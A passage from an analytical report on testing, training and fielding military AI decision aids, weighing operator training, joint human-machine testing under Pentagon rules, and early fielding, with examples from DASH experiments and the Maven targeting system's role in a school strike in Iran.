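The Declaration is not legally binding, so no court could settle the matter. Steene and Jenks explain that it adds nothing to states' existing duties under international law. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 54 states had endorsed it by March 2024 and that they planned three working groups. The process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

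REAIM, a separate series of summits, produced another non-binding document in Spain in February 2026. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that it again lists robust testing alongside staff training. According to a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS (2026), 40 states had endorsed it by late February, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 summit's document. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. For now, the quality of a force's training depends almost entirely on the force itself.

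### What armed forces teach

The US Air Force still had much of this work to do in autumn 2026. Its plans rely on AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with these agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

The Pentagon's 2020 AI Education Strategy divides staff into six groups according to whether they lead, drive, create, facilitate, embed or employ AI. The last group consists of end users, such as air-defence operators. The strategy's teaching methods include open online courses, live virtual classes in small groups and a final project on the job.

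Some units learn to use AI by introducing it gradually. Christianson and colleagues describe the Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which works on electronic warfare, the contest over radar and radio signals. In 2023 the wing planned to use machine learning first to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software, which can take years. Its engineers and operators would get used to the technology this way before relying on it to respond to an enemy's signals in near real time.

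Japan's Air Self-Defense Force has also stressed literacy education for service personnel. The defence ministry's first basic policy on AI, from July 2024, warns of errors and bias and insists on human involvement.

General courses like these serve a different purpose from qualification on a particular system. An operator could finish an excellent course on machine learning and still not know that the aid on her console mislabels silent aircraft. The case for relying on trained operators holds only if a force provides both kinds of training.

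### Operators who help to train the AI

Wood thinks operators should be involved much earlier, while the developer is still training the model. He compares opaque AI systems with dogs that armies take into combat. A handler cannot see how his dog reaches a decision, and the dog may disobey him, but he can still work with it safely because he took part in its training and knows what makes it misbehave. Wood would therefore call the people who work with such AI systems "handlers" instead of "users".

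In his proposal, handlers learn what data the developer uses, watch the model make mistakes and see how further training corrects them. They also try to trick or break the system. If a gunner who had seen damaged jets return to base had worked with the developer of the airfield's system, she might well have tested it on a jet with a dead transponder. She would have learned from the test, and the developer could also have used it to retrain the model before delivery.

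The handler then goes into the field with the system. An officer may order her to use it, but she must judge whether the law of war permits its use and halt the strike if it does not. Afterwards she helps technicians diagnose any failure. Wood argues that she should have a say in how they retrain the model because she also bears responsibility for what the system does.

Wood admits that the comparison has limits. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, whereas a fault in networked AI can spread to many weapons at once. Handlers may also grow too fond of their machines. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing each handler with a program instead of a vehicle, so that the force can lose the vehicle without the handler losing a partner.

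Another problem is that if a hundred crews use the same aid, only a few of their members can sit with the developer, and two-year postings would soon move those few elsewhere. They could become instructors, but their students would learn about the model's training second-hand. A major update could also make this first-hand experience out of date, because the retrained model may fail in new ways.

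Familiarity may not make people good at predicting behaviour either. Wood concedes that pet owners do not always predict their animals' behaviour as well as people with technical knowledge do. He offers the proposal as a sketch and leaves the technical and institutional details to later work.

In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) model a person's expertise as growing at the rate α*F* − β*C*. *F* is the feedback she gets from the AI system, *C* is her mental workload, and α and β set how much each counts. If β*C* is larger than α*F*, she loses expertise, so a busy crew may learn nothing from working with the system.

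Maathuis and Cools simulated an hour in which a person and an AI system planned a strike on air defences in a coastal city. The two learned from each other for the first half-hour. Trust then collapsed because conditions were so uncertain, faster than the oversight process could reduce the system's authority. These results follow from equations and starting values that the researchers chose, so they illustrate one way a team could fail but cannot show how often real teams would.

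An experiment they cite raises a more serious problem for the handler proposal. People and a robot worked together in a simulated urban search and rescue, with exercises to help them learn from each other. The exercises could improve people's understanding of the robot, but that did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

### Leaders who decide on war

A head of government deciding whether to go to war may depend on a briefing from an analyst who used an AI tool to sort the intelligence. Training weapon operators cannot correct errors in the sorting or the briefing. Some supporters of training therefore want to educate political leaders and their advisers, and to reform the institutions around them.

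The lessons would include how to read a model's test results. Suppose an AI tool flags ten troop movements as preparations for an attack, and eight of the flags are right. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 80 percent. If there were sixteen real preparations, its recall, the share of real cases it found, is 50 percent. A minister who hears only the first figure may not realise that the tool missed half of the real preparations. Role-playing games could let leaders practise handling faulty recommendations before a crisis.

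Education may not help if nobody in the room feels free to object. Groupthink is a group's tendency to settle on a shared view without testing it, and an AI recommendation could strengthen it by seeming to confirm what everyone already believes. After an official inquiry criticised the intelligence behind Britain's part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook telling staff that everyone can challenge a plan. It recommends outside opinions, wargames and red teams (independent groups that look for weaknesses). In 2022 the ministry set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge.

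Reformers would apply the same methods to AI. Analysts could demand an explanation before accepting a recommendation, and an audit trail would record who handled it at each stage. A red team that works too closely with leaders may start to share their assumptions, but leaders may ignore it if it is too far removed from them.

Yet an office set up to challenge the accepted view can make matters worse. Before the Iraq war, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans supplied alternative intelligence. Douglas Feith, who oversaw it, defended it as healthy criticism of the CIA, while Senator Carl Levin accused it of manipulating intelligence to support the administration's preferred policy. Leaders also have little time for courses. An Alan Turing Institute report of 2024 recommended short, optional expert briefings just before major decisions based on AI-assisted intelligence. Research on AI literacy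 courses has covered journalists, doctors and librarians but rarely intelligence analysts or ministers, so the case for these reforms rests mostly on experience with older kinds of bad advice.

### Attention and money

Critics of this position doubt that instruction changes what people notice under stress. An operator who can list in a classroom every weakness of the aid may think of none of them in the twenty seconds before a launch. The search-and-rescue experiment suggests that there is a gap between understanding and performance.

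Supporters reply that this objection applies only to lectures. Drills and fixed routines are meant to work when the operator has no time to think, and certification removes people who cannot carry them out. The F/A-18 rule is an example, since pilots must follow it during a catapult launch, one of the most stressful moments of a flight. But every launch calls for the same response, while the air-defence operator has to pick out about three wrong labels in every hundred, and a habit of confirming the label is right the other ninety-seven times. A routine check on silent tracks narrows that problem by directing her attention to them, but it does not help with wrong labels on aircraft that answer.

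The other worry is that training costs money every year, and a force that cancels a refresher course may see no harm until the next accident. The wish to save on training also affects design. Christianson and colleagues describe how Boeing programmed flight-control software to make the 737 MAX fly like an older 737, to avoid the significant pilot training that a completely new aircraft would have required. Two of the aircraft later crashed after that software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

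Supporters answer that a force can make training harder to cut by forbidding crews to use a system until they are certified on its current version. A commander who skipped the course would then lose the use of the weapon. But a wartime commander who faced a raid with an uncertified crew would probably waive the rule. Supporters also say that design needs yearly spending too, because a model's accuracy can drift, which makes new data and new tests necessary.

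Even a well-funded school depends on other people's work. Its instructors can replay the aid's mistakes only if testers have found them first.

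## The case for testing people and machine together before fielding

Testers who examine only the machine will miss many of the mistakes people make when using it. People who favour joint testing argue that a programme should not count a design control or a training course as a safeguard until somebody has tested the operators and the machine together. Until then, the developer and the training school are both guessing how operators will respond to the display during an incoming raid.

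### Why separate results do not add up

Suppose an aid mislabels 3 percent of tracks and crews catch 60 percent of its errors, so wrong labels remain on 1.2 percent of tracks. The developer then improves the aid until it mislabels only 2 percent. Crews now see fewer mistakes, check less often and catch only 20 percent of the errors. Wrong labels remain on 1.6 percent of tracks, more than before, even though the aid itself is more accurate.

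The test results for a training course can mislead in the same way. Suppose a new course for the original aid raises the share of wrong labels that crews catch from 60 to 80 percent, but also makes crews more suspicious, so they reject 2 percent of correct labels instead of 0.5 percent. Counting both kinds of mistake, the team's error rate rises from about 1.7 to about 2.5 percent. An examiner who showed the crews only wrong labels would miss the extra rejections and report that the course had worked.

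These figures are invented, and real crews may change their habits less. But neither the developer nor the school can rule out the problem alone, because the developer has no data on crews and the school has no control over the machine.

Joint tests also help a programme divide the remaining safety work between the developer and the training school. If trained crews keep missing a fault, the developer needs to fix it. If they catch it reliably after an hour's practice, the school can teach crews to spot it while the developer works on a fix. MIL-STD-882 ranks the types of remedy in general, whereas a joint test measures how well each one works with a particular system and crew.

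### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies first in a US programme, because some weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development starts and again before fielding. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The airfield's missile system is semi-autonomous because it fires only after the operator confirms. If it has no autonomous mode, it does not need the senior officials' approval, but the directive's testing rules still apply.

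Those rules require rigorous verification and validation, which check that the system meets its specification and suits its intended use. They also require realistic developmental and operational tests, and the same paragraph requires training, doctrine and tactics. Together, these measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an adaptive enemy and keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended.

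Supporters of joint testing can cite a paragraph of the directive that treats testing and training as parts of one case for confidence. However, the paragraph does not specify how much of the confidence may come from each, or require the test crews to have taken the training course. A programme could test the system with contractors, write the course afterwards and argue that it had complied.

The rule on interfaces supports joint testing more firmly. It requires an interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, give clear feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers need trained operators to check this. The two-label display may be clear to the engineer who designed it, but a graduate of the school's course, with six aircraft on her screen, may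 not realise that "hostile" sometimes means little more than "no reply".

The 2023 edition also requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that this requirement is new and links it to deep neural networks, which are often hard to explain.

Under the directive, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief oversees standards for developmental tests, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees those for operational tests. The under secretary for personnel and readiness is responsible for training policy. The armed services have to do the design, testing and training, so only the top of each service has authority over all three. A training officer who needs a list of the aid's errors may have to get it from an organisation with a different chain of command.

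The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update of this directive, and the operator's role may be changing as well. Revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If the airfield adopted such a system, the operator would have to interrupt a launch instead of confirming it. The programme would need a new joint test, because the catch rate in one role is a poor guide to the catch rate in the other.

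### The two guidebooks for developmental testers

During development, test teams can turn to two Pentagon guidebooks from 2025. They give advice and do not impose duties.

In its February guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense warns testers not to rely on average performance. Engineers can usually describe an aircraft's limits as ranges of speed, altitude and weather, and its behaviour changes smoothly within those limits. A machine-learning model can fail at scattered points throughout its normal range, and no theory predicts where they are. Standard test plans sample a few conditions and assume smooth behaviour between them, so they tend to make such a model look more predictable than it is. The Department therefore advises testers to measure worst-case performance separately. In one method, testers search for failures and use each result to choose the next test.

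The guidebook also summarises a framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which lists 13 aspects of human performance and the human-machine relationship for testers to consider. These include whether operators can predict what the system will do, whether they know its limits, and whether their trust matches its performance under different conditions. CDAO wants testers to measure workload in both normal and unusual conditions, and not to rely only on operators' own reports of how well they understood the situation. It also recommends free-play exercises, in which people and machines can interact in unscripted ways.

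The September guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act physically on their own. It excludes decision aids, so the February guidebook applies to the labelling aid. According to the September guidebook, when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The guidebook also reprints the testing rules from Directive 3000.09, which require testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the AI on new data, and to check after later changes that critical safety features have not got worse.

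The Department of Defense concedes in the same guidebook that its models and measures of human-autonomy teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. CDAO likewise found no ready-made measures for the effect of AI explanations or for unexpected behaviour that emerges when people and systems interact. This is a serious weakness in the case for joint testing, which depends on measuring teams. But testers don't need a psychological scale to count the errors a crew catches and the correct labels it rejects, or to time how long it takes. The missing measures matter more when testers try to explain why a crew failed.

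### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

Next comes operational testing, for which the Department of Defense issued Manual 5000.101 on 9 December 2024. It sets out four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who uses it | In the air-defence example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model; testers may not use it to judge operational performance | Developer | Recorded flights in which nearly every friendly aircraft answered |
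| Validation | Checks how well the model is learning and helps to adjust its settings | Developer | Other flights from the same recordings |
| Test | Measures what the finished model can and cannot do | Developer and testers | Thousands of tracks, including eleven silent friendly aircraft |
| Independent test | Measures performance on examples that appear in none of the other sets | Testers, who keep it from the developer | New tracks, including damaged jets returning to base |

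Testers keep the independent test set secret because a developer who knew its contents could tune the model to pass. The set must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike the training data. The ordinary test set may come from the same recordings as the training set and so have the same gaps. An aid could then score very well on it without being tested on a realistic sample of silent friendly aircraft.

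Keeping the independent set secret does not guarantee that it is any better. Testers must build it from existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning. If none of those scenarios includes a damaged jet returning home, the testers may overlook the dead transponder just as the developer did. According to the manual, the set should become more comprehensive over time, so testers could add such a jet after an incident or a pilot's suggestion.

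All four datasets concern only the model, and a model can pass its tests without an operator. The manual therefore lists measures of human-machine integration and explicitly counts the human as part of the system under test. Testers start with the tasks the system has to do and what might prevent it from doing them. They assess how easy the system is to use, how accurately and quickly it works, and how much work it can handle. They also examine whether users have confidence in it and can predict and interpret its actions, including when it goes beyond the conditions it can handle.

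The measure closest to the catch rate is how well users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. At the airfield, testers would record whether the operator rejected a wrong "hostile" label before the missile launched. They would also assess users' instructions and resources, and how well the team performs as a whole. The list has no pass mark and does not explicitly include the quality of training, although a tester could reasonably count the course among the users' resources.

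The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical details, and must decide in advance which changes after fielding will trigger new tests. The operational test agency plans and runs the tests. The agency and the manager jointly appoint a "trusted agent", who works with the agency to look after the test data. A joint test team, which must include AI experts, helps choose the measures of performance. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve any exceptions for programmes on his oversight list.

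Testers are also expected to help the manager include access to models and data in the contract. Otherwise, the developer may refuse access or charge extra for it. The manual assigns no task to the training command, so a test agency could follow every step without the people who write the course seeing the results.

As issued, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the airfield's aid did. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to achieve a goal through trial and error. The Department promised to extend the manual once test procedures for these other kinds matured, so programme managers should check the current version before relying on this exclusion.

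Both exclusions matter. The February guidebook lists automated defensive weapons among the uses of reinforcement learning, so the manual as issued would not cover an air-defence system that learned when to fire this way. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*, reports that more than a million personnel were already using the platform in February. Most were probably doing office work, but NDTV reports that in June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting support, and such agents usually run on generative models.

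General test rules still apply to these systems, but testers have less specific guidance to follow. The February guidebook describes generative AI testing as a discipline at a very early stage. Testing is difficult partly because people use these models for tasks the models were not trained to do, so testers have to find out which tasks the models can handle and how well.

### Crews like the ones who will fight

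A joint test can still mislead if the operators in it are unlike those who will use the system in the field. CDAO recommends assessing the quality of training on "representative warfighters" and warns against using engineers, contractors or "golden" (unusually expert) crews.

Testers might run simulated raids with 2,000 tracks, 100 of them silent. At the error rates given earlier, the aid would mislabel 40 of the silent tracks and 19 of the others. Three senior instructors would work through the raids first, with one of the developer's engineers standing behind them. Then ordinary crews who had just finished the planned course would face the same raids without the engineer.

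| Crew | Errors caught on silent tracks | Errors caught on other tracks | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors with an engineer | 36 of 40 | 14 of 19 | 9 |
| Ordinary crews after the planned course | 20 of 40 | 4 of 19 | 35 |

Instructors caught 85 percent of the errors, but crews using the same aid caught 41 percent. A commander who read only the instructors' results would expect about a quarter as many uncorrected errors as his own crews would leave.

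Some of the difference comes from experience, since the instructors have seen many more raids. The engineer also helps in ways that a test report may not record, such as restarting a frozen display or mentioning between raids that the aid has trouble with silent aircraft. Engineers should be present during the test only if they will deploy with every unit.

Test crews should not have less training than real crews. Soldiers who test a system after only a one-hour briefing may miss errors that the full course would have taught them to catch. The programme could then pay for an unnecessary redesign, or reject an aid that would have saved lives.

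The training course therefore has to exist before the operational test, although instructors need test results to write it. A programme can solve this by working in stages. Instructors draft the course from an initial list of errors found in developmental tests, and crews complete the draft course before taking part in the operational test. If the results change the course substantially, new crews should repeat the relevant part of the test.

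Expert crews can still be useful if testers report their results separately and send the engineer away. Their results show roughly how much a better course could achieve. If experts catch a fault that ordinary crews miss, it may be a training problem, provided the school can teach in a few weeks what the experts learned over years. If the experts miss it too, more training is unlikely to help, and the developer should look for a fix.

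### From a test report to a limit, a warning and a lesson

The ordinary crews in the example missed 20 errors on silent tracks. If 16 of those misses happened when an operator had more than eight tracks on her screen, the commander can set an operating limit. When an operator has more than eight tracks, nobody may fire on a silent aircraft until a second source has identified it.

Beside each silent track, the developer can add a warning that labels on such tracks are often wrong. The school can replay the 40 mislabelled tracks, first on a quiet screen and then during a busy raid, until trainees routinely check them against the flight schedule.

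The crews also missed 15 errors on aircraft that did answer the identification query. Those tracks have no visible distinguishing feature, so a warning could not single them out and an instructor could not teach trainees which labels to doubt. The developer has to work on those errors, and the commander has to know about them when deciding whether to use the aid.

Some findings are harder to express than "silent tracks" or "more than eight". The Department of Defense acknowledges that testers may struggle to describe a model's weak areas concisely to operators. Suppose the aid fails when two aircraft cross at certain angles and differ in speed by a certain amount. An operator cannot apply that description in twenty seconds. A commander could set a broader rule, such as a second check whenever two tracks cross, but crews would then spend time rechecking many correct labels and might respond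 too late to a real attack.

The limit, the warning and the lesson all change how people and machine work together, so they need testing too. Crews may stop reading a warning that appears on one track in twenty. A short trial with the new display and course would show whether crews catch more errors and whether they reject too many correct labels.

Test results also become outdated as the system changes. Manual 5000.101 requires a plan for monitoring the system after fielding, and has testers support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. CDAO recommends that training continue after fielding and adapt as the AI's behaviour changes. If a retrained aid handles silent aircraft well but confuses helicopters with drones, crews relying on last year's limit and lesson will check the wrong tracks.

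### Too many conditions and too little time

Nobody can test every situation. Ten conditions with three settings each, such as low, medium and high altitude, produce 59,049 combinations. At five minutes per combination, a crew would need about 4,900 hours to test each one once, or well over two years of eight-hour working days. The crew would still learn little about rare errors, which can take a great many trials to measure.

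Even so, the Department of Defense considers evaluation crucial, and wants testers to gather independent evidence at the points in development when they can learn most from it. Combinatorial testing can reduce the work by covering every pair of settings across those ten conditions in fewer than twenty runs. Such a plan would have paired a silent transponder with each of the other settings and would very probably have exposed the aid's main weakness. It could still miss a fault that appears only under a particular combination of three or four settings.

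Computers can search for failures much more widely by running the aid on simulated tracks overnight. Testers can then spend their limited hours with crews on the worst cases. Testers can also combine real equipment with simulation. Safety rules kept silent jets out of the trial at the range, but testers could have put a simulated one on the crew's screen without endangering anyone.

However, an automated search finds only the machine's errors. It would not reveal that a crew rejects correct labels because the display is confusing. Testers need to leave some crew time for ordinary raids and free play, and even then they will miss some problems. They can still make a claim with stated limits, covering a particular software version, course and set of conditions. A commander can use that claim as long as he does not assume it holds outside those limits.

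The complaint that independent testing is slow has some official support. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that the Department of Defense considers modernising its tests crucial to getting weapons to troops faster. It concludes that the department's policies need updating to support that effort. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons as historically lengthy.

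Advocates of joint testing reply that part of the delay comes from starting late. Adding a third label takes an afternoon if testers and operators join while the display is still a sketch, but it may need a new contract if they first see the display after the contractor has delivered the system. Testers can also reuse earlier results for parts of the system that have not changed. The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 requires approvers to use existing test results from elsewhere in government. ExecutiveGov reports that the memorandum also provides for interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk.

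The developer chose the training data and wants the aid to pass, so he is poorly placed to notice what the data left out. An independent tester needs extra time to obtain the data, write new scenarios and find crews. If the developer updates the aid every month, the force may not have enough crews to test each version properly.

A programme could limit crew tests to updates that change the labels or the display, and check the rest automatically. That would shorten the queue but not remove it, and crews whose airfield was attacked during the wait would have to defend it without the aid.

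## The case for fielding early and correcting in use

During that wait, people may die whom the untested aid could have saved. Those who want to field systems early count these deaths as a harm of testing. They add that no test range reveals every fault, so a programme should give operators a usable system soon, watch what goes wrong and send out corrections. They would move much of the safety work from before fielding to after.

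### Delay as a risk

Hegseth summed up the argument in November 2025, when he announced a new system for buying weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). In other words, he would accept a greater chance of buying faulty weapons so that troops are less likely to have to fight without the weapons they need.

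Suppose an aid would save *h* lives a month and a test would delay it by *T* months. The test has a probability *p* of finding a serious fault, which would otherwise kill *L* people before anyone noticed and corrected it. On this rough calculation, testing first saves more lives than fielding early only if *p* × *L* > *h* × *T*.

If the aid saves two lives a month and the test takes three months, the delay means six more deaths. If the test has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would kill ten people, it saves two lives on average, so the force should field the aid now. If the fault would kill a hundred people, the test saves twenty lives on average, and the force should wait.

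In peacetime *h* is close to zero, so most of the case for hurrying disappears, although crews who start early will know the aid better when a war comes. *L* depends on how quickly people notice the fault. Every crew notices a frozen display on the first day, but a wrong label on a distant target may go unnoticed for months while the aid repeats the mistake.

The argument from real use is easier to accept. In the air-defence example, safety rules kept aircraft with dead transponders off the range, but in a war damaged jets would soon start coming home with dead transponders. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds and deploys semi-autonomous drones, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because enemies camouflage them.

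A force can get some of this knowledge without firing on the aid's advice. In shadow mode, the aid labels live traffic but the crew doesn't see the labels, and engineers later compare them with what each aircraft turned out to be. A month of this at the airfield might have exposed the aid's fault with silent aircraft, but it would not have shown how crews respond to a wrong label.

### The strategy of January 2026

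Hegseth turned the argument into policy on 9 January 2026 with a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense is now called, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but does not estimate either risk.

Hegseth ordered the research and engineering chief to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", the rules the department made for itself. His list of "blockers" includes testing and certification as well as contracting, hiring and data sharing. On a plain reading, the board could waive much of the Pentagon's own testing policy, but not tests that Congress requires. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department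 now treated such barriers as operational risks.

The memorandum also directs CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to arrange with vendors for the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems on the market) to reach users within 30 days of public release. Readiness to meet that schedule becomes a main criterion for buying these models.

The strategy launched seven "pace-setting projects", each under one accountable leader. One of them, Agent Network, applies AI agents to battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Hegseth wanted developers to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and release updates faster than an enemy can adapt. CDAO is to measure deployment speed, use and effect on missions. The memorandum sets no target for the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch.

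Users were to demonstrate each project within six months, by early July. The department missed that deadline and made no statement about the projects' status, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. It had announced Agent Network in late June, but the announcement did not count as a demonstration. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that officials promised that the project would be rigorously tested and that people would keep the authority to decide on targets.

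The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 repeated the demand for new models within a month, but it also made assurance one of its four pillars and ordered standard testing methods and a reserve of outside technical experts. A War on the Rocks commentary objects that the memorandum neither assigned assurance to an office nor directed money to it, but calls the removal of many old barriers long overdue. A security authorisation for one system can take 12 to 18 months, which is far too long for a model that changes every few weeks. Congress has since written continuous authorisation into law.

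### A smaller test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get an independent view of how weapons perform in realistic conditions. By law, a weapon system needs the office's approval before full production, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support within seven days. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services kept their own test teams.

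Military Times put the office's earlier size at 82 civilians, CBS News at 118, and GAO at 126 authorised civilian posts, some of which may have been vacant. By September 2025 staffing had recovered to 45 positions.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the drop does not measure how many untested weapons went to the troops. But in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for fielding equipment. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. GAO found a greater risk of undocumented faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

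Outsiders can now see less of what the office finds. In August 2026 two members of Congress protested that it had removed its public reports from its website. A defence official explained that enemies could use AI to compile a list of US weapons' weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but buyers and legislators could also learn from the reports which faults the Pentagon had left unfixed.

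These cuts weaken the case for early fielding because a force that tests less beforehand needs more people to record errors afterwards and make sure someone fixes them. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which could do part of that work, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO also found 29 of 64 planned responsible-AI efforts incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

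### How much time AI saves

The clearest figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in 2025. In the third, six company teams and one Air Force team worked in Las Vegas with American, Canadian and British operators. They had to produce courses of action, which are plans for which forces act and in what order. A plan for a bomber might include its route, refuelling, reconnaissance and cyber support.

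People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than one minute, and the best machine solutions reached 97 percent. These initial results come from the Air Force's own account, published by the military media service DVIDS.

The comparison favors the machines because it sets the best of them against typical human performance. It also gives little evidence of how well people and machines work together. Nobody reported how well people did when they chose among machine-made plans, or how often they spotted a bad one. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand.

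Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. That is encouraging about the tools, but it doesn't show whether the operators would have noticed any. One lieutenant arrived sceptical, found some of the plans to be "about 80% solutions" and left trusting the tools more. Her judgement may have been correct, but confirming it would require a test with planted errors.

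*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in an earlier DASH run, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander can read them all, so the systems ranked them. A ranking error could hide the best plan without anything on the screen looking wrong.

US Army officers have made similar claims. During the African Lion exercise in Morocco in 2026, a lieutenant colonel told CBS News, for *AI warfare is here* (2026), that a decision that might once have taken two or three hours took three minutes, an estimate based on one drill. Another officer estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 soldiers in a practice breach of enemy lines, one of the most dangerous jobs in the army. If that held in combat, it would be easy to count the soldiers who died because fielding was delayed.

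Soldiers at the African Lion exercise used Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines sensor data and intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps had worked on Maven for years, and engineers revised it between exercises in response to soldiers' complaints. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting efficiency of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Her case study is the best support for letting operators and developers improve a system together, but it measures output in exercises, not how many targets were wrong.

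Maven was less accurate than human analysts, according to figures from the same corps reported in War on the Rocks. As of 2024, it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the analysts. At those rates, if an analyst checks 100 objects while Maven checks 1,000, the analyst gets 84 right and 16 wrong, and Maven gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Maven's speed would then yield about seven times as many correct identifications, but also 25 times as many errors for somebody to catch. The figures are two years old, and no public data show whether the gap has closed.

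### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command used Maven, which draws on Anthropic's language model Claude, to help produce and rank the targets. Maven generated roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to War on the Rocks, while The Washington Post, as cited by Military Times, reported hundreds of strike coordinates. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

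On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in its internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff knew within hours that the missiles were American.

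Outsiders can see some of what went wrong. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school operated openly and had its own website.

The rest of this account depends largely on officials who spoke anonymously. They said that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore went into Maven with its old military classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff using Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some of them expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials said these staff relied on it too much. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, because the lack of a warning reassured people who might otherwise have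 checked.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence. Former military officials blamed people who had supplied old data. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. The reporting also does not establish what Claude contributed to this target.

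Nobody has shown that a slower process would have saved the school either. Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials could not say whether a review would have prompted a warning.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Supporters of early fielding can point out that this correction came within months and now protects every user. But *L* in the earlier calculation was more than 150 deaths, and testers could have checked beforehand whether staff noticed out-of-date intelligence by planting some in a practice target list.

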